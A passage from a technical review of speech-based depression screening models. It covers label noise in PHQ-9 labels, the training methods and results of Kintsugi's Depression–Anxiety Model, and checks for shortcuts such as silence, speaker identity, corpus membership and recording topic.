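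Two other results are less encouraging. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, allow label errors to depend on both the person's features and the true class. They prove that in the worst case the remaining error can't fall below a level proportional to the average noise rate, and that removing this limit requires clean samples or strong assumptions. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) covers a milder case, in which errors don't depend on the person's features but may be more common in one class than the other. If developers don't know the two error rates, they can't identify the best classifier from noisy labels unless both classes are equally common. The model may still rank people correctly, but developers can't tell where to set the threshold.

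Errors in PHQ-9 labels seem to be unevenly distributed. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) studied users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot, who filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation. The researchers used a language model to find statements in the users' first week of conversations that clearly contradicted their PHQ-9 totals. It found such statements in 10.1% of all transcripts, but in 33.3% of those from users whose totals indicated minimal symptoms. Of all users, 7.1% had given the same answer to every questionnaire item.

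These rates are rough because a language model did the audit and because people who seek out such a chatbot while reporting almost no symptoms are unusual. But people with very low totals are a classifier's clearest examples of healthy people, so errors in those totals could be especially harmful.

Deliberately misleading data are worse still. Diochnos gives a proof that if an adversary can choose both the examples and their labels, no method can guarantee an error rate below e when the adversary controls a share of e/(1 + e) or more of the examples. For a target error rate of 10%, that share is about 9%. People who fake survey entries want the payment and don't design their answers to mislead a model, so real fraud should do less damage. Still, removing fraudulent entries is safer than trying to outnumber them.

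### How many recordings a model needs

Label noise is only one reason speech models need large datasets. In *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models*, Rutowski, Harati and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy grows with the amount of data. Their company, Ellipsis Health, had paid thousands of Americans to answer personal questions aloud on their own devices and then complete the PHQ-8. The team trained one model on transcripts and another on sound, using between 200 and about 51,000 spoken responses. They repeated the experiment 25 times for each combination of training and test size, using different random samples.

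With 200 or 500 training responses, AUC was low and varied enough to overlap with chance. The transcript model clearly improved at 2,000 responses and the sound model only at 20,000, though the team tested no sizes between those two. Rutowski and colleagues suggest that earlier training explains the difference, since the transcript model had already learned from 80 gigabytes of text and the sound model from only 1,000 hours of speech. They also cite a finding that, for the same total speaking time, short samples from many speakers work better than long samples from a few.

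Clean labels would reduce these requirements, but probably not enough for most clinical datasets. If the questionnaire's errors were random and affected 15% of labels, 20,000 responses would be about as useful as 10,000 with perfect labels. The Androids Corpus, for example, has 228 recordings. A team with that little data has to start from a network that already represents speech well and train only a small part of it.

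### The Kintsugi model

The Depression–Anxiety Model of Abramenko and colleagues combines such a network with many noisy labels. The dataset contains 64,828 recordings, reportedly from 34,457 people, and the training set includes 43,945 of these, from 23,743 people. The average recording lasts 56 seconds. If 15% of labels were randomly wrong, the training set would be about as informative as one with 11,600 people and perfect labels, which is roughly a hundred times the size of Androids.

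The description of *dam-dataset* and the model card for *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* both state that clinicians administered some of the questionnaires, but the paper describes the questionnaires as self-administered. Either way, the labels come from questionnaires, since a PHQ-9 is not a diagnosis even when a clinician reads it aloud. None of the three documents gives the number of questionnaires that clinicians administered. This number matters because people may answer a clinician differently from a form, which would add another uneven source of error.

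Abramenko and colleagues compared four networks that other developers had trained on speech, using each as the backbone. Two versions of Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours to transcribe speech, reached AUCs of 0.687 and 0.668. Two networks trained on about 4,000 hours to recognise speakers reached 0.640 and 0.630. The researchers credit Whisper's larger amount of training data, but the networks had also learned different tasks, and transcription may be better preparation.

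They chose the small English version of Whisper and left its original weights unchanged. They used a method called LoRA, which adds pairs of much thinner matrices alongside the model's large weight matrices, and trained only these pairs and a few new layers on top. For a matrix of 768 by 768, this means training about 49,000 numbers instead of 590,000. With fewer numbers to adjust, the model has less capacity to memorise wrong labels.

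**The ordinal loss.** As described earlier, the model gives each recording one score, s, and uses it to answer 27 questions of the form "is the PHQ-9 total at least k?" Each question has its own offset, b(k), which training also adjusts. The model's estimated probability of a "yes" is

p(k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + b(k)))

For a person with a total of y, the correct answer is "yes" up to k = y and "no" above it. The loss adds up the penalties for all 27 questions:

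loss = −[log p(1) + … + log p(y)] − [log(1 − p(y + 1)) + … + log(1 − p(27))]

The version printed in the paper leaves out the logistic function that turns s + b(k) into a probability. Suppose someone has a total of 12, and the model gives a probability of 0.48 that the total is at least 10 and 0.27 that it is at least 15. The total is above 10, so the first penalty is −log 0.48, or 0.73. It is below 15, so the second penalty is −log(1 − 0.27), or 0.31.

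This loss reduces the effect of small label errors. If a person's true total is 9, ticking one box too high makes a yes-or-no label at the cutoff of 10 completely wrong but changes the answer to only one of the 27 questions. Large errors remain harmful, because a healthy person who answers at random typically gets about half of the 27 questions wrong.

With this loss alone, the model reached a sensitivity and specificity of 67.5% after a few passes through the data. It then quickly began to overfit, continuing to improve on the training recordings while getting worse on new ones.

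**The penalty on differences between clips.** To slow down overfitting, the team trained on two clips from each speaker at a time and penalised any difference between their scores:

penalty = ¼ × (score of clip 1 − score of clip 2)²

The penalty is the variance of the two scores. If the clips score 0.9 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.09. The team gave it 40 times the weight of the ordinal loss. A model can memorise a wrong label by using an incidental feature of one clip, such as an unusual word or the sound of a passing car. The penalty discourages this because such a feature would raise one score and not the other. The penalty alone would be smallest if everyone got the same score, so training has to balance it against the ordinal loss.

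Sensitivity and specificity rose to 69.7%, the largest gain of any step. The team also changed how it cut the clips in this step, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain. The penalty does not correct wrong labels, because both clips carry the same questionnaire total and any error in it affects both. The speaker recorded them within a few minutes, usually in the same room and on the same phone, so the penalty does nothing to stop the model from using the microphone or the speaker's identity. Because the penalty does not use labels, developers could also apply it to unlabeled recordings, which Abramenko and colleagues leave for future work.

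**Distillation from text.** What people say also carries information, even when they talk about a favourite holiday. A model that used only transcripts reached 68.3%, slightly more than the first audio model. Because of privacy and consent, Kintsugi could release only a model that doesn't transcribe speech, so the team used transcripts only in training.

It first built a "teacher" that adds the scores of the audio and the transcript models, which reached 71.0%. It then trained a "student" that receives only the audio. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's scores instead of the questionnaire totals, by minimising

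(student's score − teacher's score)² + penalty on differences between clips

Distillation can reduce the effect of random label errors. If two people sound alike and say similar things, but one has a total of 4 and the other 14, no model can predict both totals from the recordings. The teacher gives them similar scores between 4 and 14, which the student can learn to match. The student also learns any systematic error the teacher has learned. The student reached 70.3%.

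The last version replaces the student with a second audio network, which learned to reproduce the 768 numbers that BERT, a text model, computes from the transcript. A final set of layers combines this network with the audio model from the second step. Kintsugi released this version, which reached 71.1%.

| Version | Sensitivity and specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper with the ordinal loss | 67.5% | 0.740 |
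| With the penalty on differences between clips | 69.7% | 0.771 |
| Student trained on the teacher's scores | 70.3% | 0.779 |
| Second version plus a network that imitates a text model (released) | 71.1% | 0.788 |

Each figure averages the results at PHQ-9 cutoffs of 10 and 15. Compared with the first version, the released model correctly classifies between three and four more of every 100 people on each side of the cutoff. The differences among the last three versions are small. With 5,353 people in the test set, each figure has a margin of error from chance of a little over one point either way, but comparisons between versions are more precise because they use the same people. Abramenko and colleagues also picked the teacher by its results on the test set, which may slightly inflate the student's result.

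The model card describes the model as working without linguistic content, but one of its two audio networks learned from transcripts, and the model's accuracy fell when cloned voices all read the same passage. The paper also doesn't establish to what extent label noise limited the model's performance. The team would have needed a set of recordings with better labels to measure this.

### Weekly voice diaries from 284 German adults

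A German study had far fewer participants but much more information about each. In 2026, Emden, Richter and colleagues, in *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark*, reported on 3,151 voice diaries that 284 adults had recorded on their own phones. Once a week, an app asked them how they had felt in the past week, and they answered for one to three minutes. Structured DSM-IV interviews had established that 128 of them had current or past major depression and that the other 156 had no history of mental disorder.

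The clinical interviews determined which group each participant belonged to, but the models were trained to predict scores on the Beck Depression Inventory, a self-report questionnaire with totals from 0 to 63. Participants completed it in the app within a week of each diary. The training label is therefore a self-report, like the PHQ-9, even though the participants are clinically well described.

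| Model | Average error, in points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 6.24 | None |
| Best model using only sound | 5.54 | 6% |
| Best single model using transcripts | 4.65 | 34% |
| Two transcript models combined | 4.37 | 41% |
| Best model for patients only | 6.74 | 20% |

Part of the 41% comes from telling patients and healthy participants apart. The average total was 12.1 in patients' diaries and 3.5 in healthy participants' diaries. Based on the published averages and spreads, group alone would explain about 28% of the variation. When Emden and colleagues used only the patients' diaries, the explained variation fell to 20%. They also trained separate models for people with at least ten diaries, to predict changes from week to week. These models detected a worsening of three or five points barely better than chance.

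The dataset is effectively smaller than its number of diaries, because half of the participants recorded no more than two and one person recorded 282, or 9% of the total. The poor result for sound alone fits Rutowski and colleagues' finding that acoustic models need many thousands of examples from many speakers.

This study's results can't be ranked against Kintsugi's. Its average error of 4.37 points on one questionnaire can't be compared with Kintsugi's sensitivity and specificity at two cutoffs on another. The German participants answered a question about their feelings, and the best models read their words, so some diaries practically describe the symptoms on the questionnaire. Kintsugi's participants talked about neutral subjects, and the model received only the sound of their speech. The languages and the mix of participants also differ.

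The German team's best single model and Kintsugi's model had similar AUCs, 0.77 and 0.788, but they were tested on different tasks. The German model separated healthy participants from people who had ever had major depression, some of whom had recovered. Kintsugi's was tested against people's answers to a questionnaire about the past two weeks. To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would have to train a model on each kind of data and test both on the same new people, against the same diagnostic interviews.

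### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often their labels are wrong, they can build this into training. In forward correction, the model estimates the probability p that a person is depressed, and the software converts it into the probability q that the person's questionnaire is positive:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

If the model estimates a probability p of 0.30 that a person has the condition, then a questionnaire with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity has a probability q of 0.36 of being positive. Training compares q with the questionnaire result, and the developer uses p as the prediction once the model is trained. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier* (2025) gives the general formula, which uses a matrix of error rates to cover more than two classes. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*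 (2016) proves that another version, backward correction, which multiplies the losses by the inverse of this matrix, gives the same loss on average as clean labels would.

The method needs accurate error rates. Developers can estimate them from a small clean sample, one of several options in *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020). Using rates from another population is risky. The PHQ-9 was 85% sensitive and specific in the pooled studies, but 66% sensitive and 80% specific among Bauer and colleagues' former inpatients. If a developer used the pooled rates to correct a model for those inpatients, the model would estimate a 60% chance of depression from a voice that really indicates an 80% chance.

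Correction also fails when the errors depend on the person, because one pair of error rates cannot describe both the exhausted parent and everyone else. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes extensions that estimate separate rates for different examples, but these need further assumptions or examples whose labels are probably right. Large networks can also undo the correction, so developers still need to stop training early. *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) trained image classifiers with 20% of the labels flipped, and every method using forward correction eventually memorised the wrong labels and became less accurate on new images.

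Even when correction works, it may not improve AUC much, because q always rises with p in the formula and ranking people by either gives the same order. The main benefit is more accurate probabilities, which help in setting a threshold. *Label Noise* (2024) argues that ignoring the noise is, in theory, close to the best possible strategy. Its practical recipe, a simple classifier on top of a network trained without labels, set a record on an image dataset with noisy labels. Kintsugi similarly uses an existing network and trains only a small part of it.

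### Labels from other models

Developers can also use a model to label recordings or conversations that have no questionnaire. Tieleman and colleagues had PHQ-9 totals for 3,111 training users, and more than 80% of the people in their dataset scored 10 or above. They used a large language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate totals for other users and kept only the low estimates. Then they used their own model to label more people across the whole range, and updated those labels as the model improved. This expanded the training set to 5,524 users.

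The main measure, the average error across five severity levels counted equally, fell from 4.67 points to 4.26. Giving more weight to rare total scores, without adding anyone, lowered it to 4.31, so most of the gain seems to come from correcting the imbalance. The final system, which averages two models, still placed only one of 29 people with minimal symptoms at the right level.

Labels generated by a model repeat that model's mistakes, as distillation does. Adding thousands of them can enlarge a dataset without reducing its systematic error.

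### Fine-tuning on a small clinical set

Only clean labels or strong assumptions can remove systematic error, so an obvious plan is to train a model on many questionnaires first, then adjust it on a few hundred people with SCID-5 diagnoses. Kintsugi's planned pilot, with up to 500 people who record on their own devices, could supply this second dataset. Neither Abramenko and colleagues nor Emden and colleagues tested this plan, so its benefit for depression screening from speech has yet to be measured.

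The number of cases limits how much of the model developers can adjust. If 20% of 500 people are depressed, the set has 100 cases. The last layers of Kintsugi's model, which turn its shared features into a depression score, contain more than 8,000 adjustable numbers, and 100 cases are too few to set them all freely. A safer option is to adjust only two numbers, a and c, in

probability of depression = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + c))

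Calibration converts the questionnaire-based score into a probability of a diagnosis. It can correct a threshold that is too high or too low, but it doesn't change how people are ranked. If the model scores exhausted people higher than depressed people, it will still do so after calibration. To change the ranking, developers have to retrain at least some of the model's layers, with strong limits on how far the weights can move.

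Fine-tuning can also make a model worse if the clinical recordings come from a different setting than the one where it will be used. A model fine-tuned on consultation-room recordings may adapt to the sound of the room as well as to signs of the diagnosis. The interviewed people should record themselves the same way future users will, and developers need a separate group of interviewed people for the final test.

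### Training for other rooms and other datasets

Noise augmentation deals with errors in the sound. The software adds background noise, echo or the response of another microphone to training recordings and leaves the labels unchanged. To reach a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, it multiplies the noise by

√(speech power / (noise power × 10^(ratio in dB / 10)))

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, for example, the added noise has a tenth of the power of the speech. Training on the same voice with and without a television in the background makes the model less likely to associate the television with the label.

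Developers must add noise equally to recordings with positive and negative labels, or they create a new shortcut. In the ventilator example, if they added street noise to every recording, the hum would still perfectly predict the label. Adding the same hum to the healthy group's recordings would help more. Augmentation doesn't correct wrong labels or prepare a model for distortions that the software doesn't imitate, such as a phone's noise suppression. Heavy noise can also cover the quiet breaths and pauses that the model uses.

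Domain-adversarial training tries to remove unwanted information from the model itself. Tabaraei and colleagues used it on the interviews in the Androids Corpus, with each speaker as a separate "domain". Their system has three parts. The first turns sound and transcript into a list of features, the second predicts depression from the features, and the third tries to identify the speaker from them. In ordinary training, all parts would change so as to reduce the errors of both predictions. Here, a step called gradient reversal flips the sign of the speaker-identification signal before it reaches the first part:

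change to the features follows: depression error − λ × speaker error

The first part therefore learns features that help predict depression and make the speaker harder to identify. The team set λ, the weight on the second aim, to 0.5.

Accuracy rose from 90.7% to 93.2%, or about three more people out of 116, but the difference was not statistically significant. The team used only one dataset, so the experiment can't show whether the method helps with recordings from elsewhere. Treating each speaker as a domain also creates a conflict, because each person in the corpus is either depressed or not. Depression is therefore one of the things that distinguish speakers, and removing all of those differences would also remove the signs of depression.

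The method is more often used to adapt a model to a new dataset, with recordings from that dataset but without their labels. *Robust Cross-Domain Speech-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection via Iterative Adversarial Self-Training* (2026) tested this on speech from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. Adversarial training improved accuracy on the new dataset for most types of model, by widely varying amounts. Self-training, in which the model labels the new recordings and then trains on those labels, also improved accuracy on the new dataset. Accuracy on the original dataset sometimes fell slightly. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) evaluates a change of dataset separately from a change in noise. Developers should do the same, since a method that works in a noisy room may not work with new speakers and new questions.

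Adversarial adaptation is particularly risky when depression is much more common in one dataset than in the other. If the method fully succeeds, the features have the same distribution in both datasets, and any threshold flags the same share of people in each. A model that flags 45% of online volunteers would also flag 45% of people in a population where 13% score above the cutoff. At least 32 of every 100 people would be wrongly flagged, even if the questionnaire is taken as correct. The same problem arises when all the depressed participants come from a clinic and all the healthy ones from an online survey. Setting and illness then coincide exactly, so no training method can separate them without recordings of healthy people in the clinic or depressed people at home.

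## Checking whether the model detects illness or something else

A model that has learned to recognise a clinic instead of an illness can still do well on test recordings from that clinic, so developers have to look for such shortcuts directly. Most checks remove the part of the input that should carry signs of depression, or hold constant something that shouldn't matter, and measure how much the model's accuracy changes.

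| Check | What to feed the model | Alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Only the gaps between stretches of speech | Accuracy well above guessing |
| Speaker identity | Recordings of people in the training set, then of new people | Much higher accuracy for the familiar people |
| Dataset identity | Only the name of the dataset or clinic | Accuracy close to the full model's |
| Matching | Ill and well people who are alike in other ways | A large fall in accuracy |
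| Content | The same words from everyone, or several topics from one person | Scores that follow the topic |
| Specificity | People with a different condition | Scores as high as for depressed people |
| Interviewer | Only the interviewer's words | Accuracy as high as with the patient's words |

### Silence

One check uses software to cut the speech out of each recording and join what is left, which is mostly room noise, microphone hiss and some breathing. If a model can still tell ill people from well ones from this audio, the two groups' recordings differ in something other than speech.

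The clearest case is from dementia research. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested models on the Pitt corpus, in which interviewers asked people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy older people to describe a picture. A model trained on the full recordings was 97.2% accurate, and one trained only on the silences was 98.9% accurate. On Mandarin recordings of the same task, a model trained on the silences was 57.3% accurate, about what it would get by calling everyone healthy. When the team removed steady background noise from the Pitt recordings and evened out their volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on the silences and 82% on the full recordings. The same processing hardly changed the results for full Mandarin recordings, so it probably did little damage to the speech.

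Jouaiti and Ma then ran the silence test on five other corpora with three sets of features: 6,373 hand-designed sound measurements, a smaller set of 88, and the output of wav2vec 2.0, a network already trained on large amounts of speech. They scored the models with weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the groups in proportion to their size. The ranges below cover the three feature sets before any noise removal. The last column shows what a model would score by giving everyone the most common answer, assuming the test set has the same mix of groups as the whole corpus.

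| Corpus | What the model predicts | Full recording | Silence only | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-DAIC | Depression | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.66 |
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a speech disorder | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.37 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.35 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.41 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.68–0.85 | 0.71–0.89 | Unknown |

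In 8 of the 15 comparisons, models scored at least as high on silence alone as on the full recording. Everyone in the UCLASS corpus stutters, so Jouaiti and Ma had the model predict where each recording took place, and it reached 0.89 from silence alone. If a team recorded patients at one of those sites and healthy volunteers at the other, a model could use the site to predict the diagnosis.

Jouaiti and Ma also treat the similar scores for silence and speech in E-DAIC as a sign of a possible shortcut, but this inference is weak. Because they count only 66 depressed people among the 275 participants, a model that labels everyone "not depressed" is right about 76% of the time. Its F1 is 0.86 for people who are not depressed and 0 for those who are, with a weighted average of 0.66. The models scored 0.66, 0.75 and 0.74 on full recordings and 0.67, 0.66 and 0.74 on silence. With only about 55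 people in the test set, chance alone could raise or lower a score by about 0.1. The results are therefore at least as consistent with models that learned very little from speech or silence as with a strong shortcut, which should have produced a high score on silence, as in the Pitt corpus.

The E-DAIC result has two further problems. With all three feature sets, the model scored the same, to two decimal places, on the first second of each recording as on the whole recording, even though the participant is silent in most of those first seconds. Three such matches would be a surprising coincidence, so a processing error is possible.

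The other problem is the labels. According to *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health* (2024), 20 E-DAIC participants who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 are labeled "not depressed" in the distributed files. Correcting these labels raises the number of depressed participants from 66 to 86, which matches the number implied by Ishikawa and Duke's results. If Jouaiti and Ma used the uncorrected labels, as their counts suggest, almost a quarter of the depressed participants were mislabeled, which would also make a model look weak. With corrected labels, a model that always answered "not depressed" would score 0.56 instead of 0.66.

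TORGO's high scores on silence are weak evidence because only about three of the corpus's 15 speakers were in the test set. Neurovoz provides better evidence, because its groups are almost equal in size and its scores on silence were well above chance. Noise removal lowered those scores to between 0.48 and 0.62 but barely changed the scores on full recordings. This is what we would expect if background noise differed between the groups and the speech also carried real signs of Parkinson's disease. According to the corpus's protocol, everyone was recorded in the same environment with the same equipment, so those precautions may not have been enough to keep the noise the same.

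Developers can avoid the ambiguity of the E-DAIC result by reporting AUC, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 regardless of how many people are depressed. They should also repeat the test with different splits of the data, and with randomly shuffled labels to see how high a score can occur by chance.

A high score on silence shows that a shortcut is available, but a model trained on speech may not use it. Developers can check whether it does by running the trained model on silence and comparing its scores for depressed and well people. Silence can also contain signs of illness, such as changes in breathing. A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts, because microphones also change how voices sound. A phone's noise suppression may also remove background noise from the pauses but leave other differences in the speech.

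### Speaker identity

If the same person appears in the training and test sets, a model can recognise the voice and repeat the label it learned for that person. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much this improves the model's test results. They cut the DAIC-WOZ interviews of 189 people into 6,545 pieces and set aside 38 people for testing. The test set contained 714 pieces, half of those from the 38 people.

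Each model trained on 5,117 pieces. In one version of the experiment, all of these came from the other 151 people. In the other, the team replaced 714 of them (14%) with the remaining pieces from the 38 test speakers. Both versions used the same test set.

| Model, with the speech network retrained | Accuracy on new speakers | Accuracy on familiar speakers | Familiar speakers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
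| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | 58.7% | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| The same, trained to ignore the speaker | 62.4% | 94.8% | 67.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | 70.3% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| XLS-R, a multilingual version, plus sound measurements | 58.7% | 67.0% | 4.6% |

The last column shows how often a classifier correctly identified which of the 38 people was speaking. Guessing would be right 2.6% of the time. The models that identified speakers well scored 28 to 39 percentage points higher on familiar voices, while the model that couldn't scored only 8 points higher. Domain-adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal the speaker, only partly solved the problem.

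The 58.7% accuracy on new speakers is only about four points better than a model would get by giving every piece the same answer. Another version of the XLS-R model scored 54.8% on both familiar and new speakers, and its F1 exactly matches that of a model that always gives the same answer.

Yeh and colleagues compare the familiar-speaker condition to a patient who returns for another diagnosis. But each person in DAIC-WOZ gave only one interview, so the model may have recognised the recording session as well as the voice. A returning patient may also have recovered, and a model that relies on recognising the voice would then give the old, incorrect label.

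Some published studies still make the error of training and testing a model on the same people. *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning* (Danylenko and Unold, 2026) reviewed work on DAIC-WOZ. According to Ishikawa and Duke, at least six of the 66 studies whose quality it assessed made this error, and another 16 gave too little detail to tell.

The error could also affect Kintsugi's newer model, because its published counts have an unexplained difference of 686 people. In the worst case, all 686 would be in both the training and test sets, making up 13% of the test set. If the model classified 98% of them correctly, its sensitivity and specificity for everyone else would be about 67% instead of 71%.

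A speaker-disjoint split prevents a model from recognising individuals, but the model can still use traits that many people share, such as age, sex or accent.

### Dataset identity

Developers often combine small datasets to get enough recordings. If the share of depressed people differs between the datasets, a model can use the source of a recording as a shortcut for predicting depression. Suppose a team combines 100 clinic recordings, 60 of them from depressed people, with 100 phone recordings, 20 of them from depressed people. A program that scores every clinic recording 0.6 and every phone recording 0.2, without analysing any sound, has an AUC of 0.71.

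Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, give a formula for this figure. Each pair of one depressed and one well person scores 1 if the depressed person comes from the dataset with the higher share of depressed people, ½ if both people come from the same dataset or from datasets with equal shares, and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the average score over all pairs.

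One study examined five speech corpora with 590 speakers in total, including DAIC-WOZ and Androids. The share of speakers with depression ranged from 11% to 52% across the corpora, so predicting depression only from which corpus a speaker belonged to gave an AUC of 0.697. Simple classifiers could identify the corpus from the sound with at least 97.5% accuracy. Depression models trained and tested on the combined data, with no speaker in both sets, had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.73, about the same as predicting from the corpus alone.

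To test whether the models used this information, Polak and colleagues compared results on the combined data with results on a corpus they had left out of training. One speech network's AUC was 0.206 higher on the combined data. When they removed people until about 19% of each corpus was depressed, the gap shrank to 0.023. Removing a similar number of people without changing the share who were depressed did not change the gap. The difference in shares between corpora therefore seems to explain much of the gap for that network.

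A second experiment suggests a smaller effect. The team shuffled the labels within each corpus, so that only the corpus could help predict them, and found an average gap of 0.060 across four networks. The size of the effect therefore remains uncertain, and a developer cannot correct a model's result by subtracting the corpus-only AUC.

The calculation takes a few minutes and needs no audio, so developers should do it before they train anything. It works just as well for comparing phone models, clinics or recruitment adverts within a single dataset.

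### Matched comparison

Differences in how people enter a study can also create shortcuts. Suppose 80% of infected people in a study have a cough and 20% of uninfected people do. A program that detects only coughs has an AUC of 0.80. If researchers test it on matched groups, meaning infected and uninfected people chosen so that they cough equally often, the AUC falls to 0.50.

Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, made this check on a large scale with recordings that people made on their own phones and computers. The 67,842 participants in England read out a sentence, breathed out sharply and coughed. All of them had taken a laboratory test for the virus, and 23,514 were positive. The labels came from these tests, so they were much less noisy than questionnaire labels.

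Most participants came from a national testing service that people used mainly when they had symptoms. Others came from a survey that invited a random sample of the population. As a result, symptoms and infection were much more strongly correlated in the study (0.66) than in the general population, where the researchers estimated a correlation of 0.15.

With a random split of participants, the best model had an AUC of 0.846. The team also built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched on age group, gender, recruitment channel and six indicators of symptoms or respiratory illness. AUC fell to 0.619 on this matched set, and matching the training data too raised it only to 0.635. Further analyses suggested that some of the remaining accuracy came from factors the team hadn't measured, perhaps including the recording environment, but the results were inconclusive.

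The model had probably learned to detect symptoms that people could report themselves. In a test set designed to resemble the general population, a simple model based on reported symptoms and personal details had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for audio. Combining the two gave 0.787, so audio added a little. At the time, 44 of the 93 papers that Coppock and colleagues had found on the subject reported accuracy above 0.90.

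A large dataset of self-recorded speech therefore doesn't prevent shortcuts, even when the labels are good. Similar problems are likely in depression research, where volunteers who suspect they are ill may differ from the others in age, income or equipment. A developer could match each person who scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9 with someone who scores below 10 but has the same age group, sex and income and a recording of similar sound quality. Kintsugi's released file contains the information needed for this matching.

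Developers have to choose matching factors carefully. Coppock and colleagues matched on symptoms because they wanted to know what audio could add to a symptom checklist. But tiredness and poor sleep are part of depression, so matching on them removes some of the difference a depression model should detect, and a fall in AUC no longer proves that the model used a shortcut. Matching also controls only for what the researchers recorded, and the AUC among matched people doesn't predict the model's accuracy in an ordinary clinic, where ill and well people differ in many ways.

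### Words and topics

Kintsugi's participants spoke about neutral subjects, but they chose from several prompts, and what people say about a favourite holiday or sport can reflect their age, interests or mood. To test how much their model depends on words, Abramenko and colleagues used speech-synthesis software to clone the voices in 590 test-set recordings and had every clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. They repeated the test with a passage from *1984*.

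| Recording | Sensitivity and specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 70.3% | 0.79 |
| Clones reading *Frankenstein* | 61.9% | 0.69 |
| Clones reading *1984* | 61.8% | 0.67 |

The model kept about 60% to 65% of its advantage over guessing. With 590 recordings, each AUC could vary by about 0.05 by chance, so the results are clearly above 0.5. Abramenko and colleagues conclude that the voice itself carries signs of depression and that words add more.

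The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that something other than the words helps predict PHQ-9 scores. A cloned voice keeps characteristics such as the speaker's apparent age and sex, and possibly some of the sound of the original microphone. Any of these could predict the score without being a sign of illness. The clones may also have lost real signs of depression, because synthesis software can change a person's pace, pauses and intonation. As the researchers note, the model had never trained on synthetic speech or on people reading novels, so the words may not explain all of the fall in accuracy. To separate these effects, developers could ask participants to read a fixed passage themselves, then compare depressed and well people of the same age and sex.

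Ishikawa and Duke used a language model to find parts of the E-DAIC interviews in which participants talked a lot about symptoms of depression, and parts in which the same people hardly mentioned them. They then compared how a text model and an audio model scored the two kinds of passage.

The text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average in the passages with many symptoms, while the audio model's was 0.004 lower. When the team repeated the experiment with five random starting points, the text model's estimate rose every time and the audio model's barely changed.

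A change of 0.42 is large enough to reverse a result. Someone who scores 0.20 while talking about work could score 0.62 while describing poor sleep. Clinicians also diagnose depression partly from what people say about their symptoms, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But a text model that depends on such statements may be of little use when people talk about something else, and it may flag a healthy person who answers a question about sleep.

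A model that had learned nothing would be just as steady as the audio model, so the audio result doesn't establish that the model responds to a lasting quality of the voice. Developers should report AUC separately for each kind of passage. A useful model would still rank depressed people above well ones when neither group mentions symptoms. The exact figures also depend on which passages the language model chose, and Ishikawa and Duke had no experts choose passages for comparison.

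### Depression or general distress

A model can pass all these checks and still respond to something broader than depression. Kintsugi's model produces separate scores for depression and anxiety. Participants' totals on the depression and anxiety questionnaires have a correlation of 0.846, because the conditions often occur together. But the model's two scores have a correlation of 0.999, so either one almost completely predicts the other.

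If one person has severe anxiety and little depression, and another has the reverse, the model should give the first person the higher anxiety score and the second the higher depression score. But with a correlation of 0.999 between the two scores, the model almost always ranks two people in the same order on both scales, so a clinic that receives both scores learns practically nothing from the second one.

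Abramenko and colleagues call the reason an open question. Random errors in the questionnaires could make depression and anxiety seem less closely related than they are. If 10% of the variation in each total score were random, the correlation without those errors would be about 0.94, so such errors can explain only part of the difference.

More likely, the model detects a single thing that depression and anxiety share, such as general distress. If the voice reveals distress but not its type, the best estimate of both questionnaire totals rises with distress, so the two scores move together even though people's actual totals don't. The model's design may contribute, since both scores come from the same 64 features and training never specifically rewarded the model for telling the conditions apart. The scores will also be almost identical if the model relies mainly on a shortcut, such as age,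 sex or a cheap microphone, that predicts both totals.

Lin found a similar problem when language models rated depression from interview transcripts. Only 4% of the 880 raters tracked the PHQ-8 significantly better than they tracked a questionnaire about post-traumatic stress. The two questionnaires have a correlation of 0.84 in this group, so the data cannot show whether the raters confused the conditions. But among people below the depression cutoff, those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress were flagged more often than their PHQ-8 totals would predict. People who talked more were also flagged more often, whatever their PHQ-8 totals, so a model could easily use how much someone says as a shortcut.

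Developers can test for specificity by grouping people with similar anxiety scores and calculating the AUC for depression within each group. If the AUC is close to 0.5, the depression score adds little to a measure of anxiety. A better test would use structured interviews that cover several disorders and include people with an anxiety disorder but not depression. A score for general distress could still be useful for screening if a clinician assesses everyone who is flagged, but developers shouldn't describe it as a depression score.

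### Shortcuts from the interviewer

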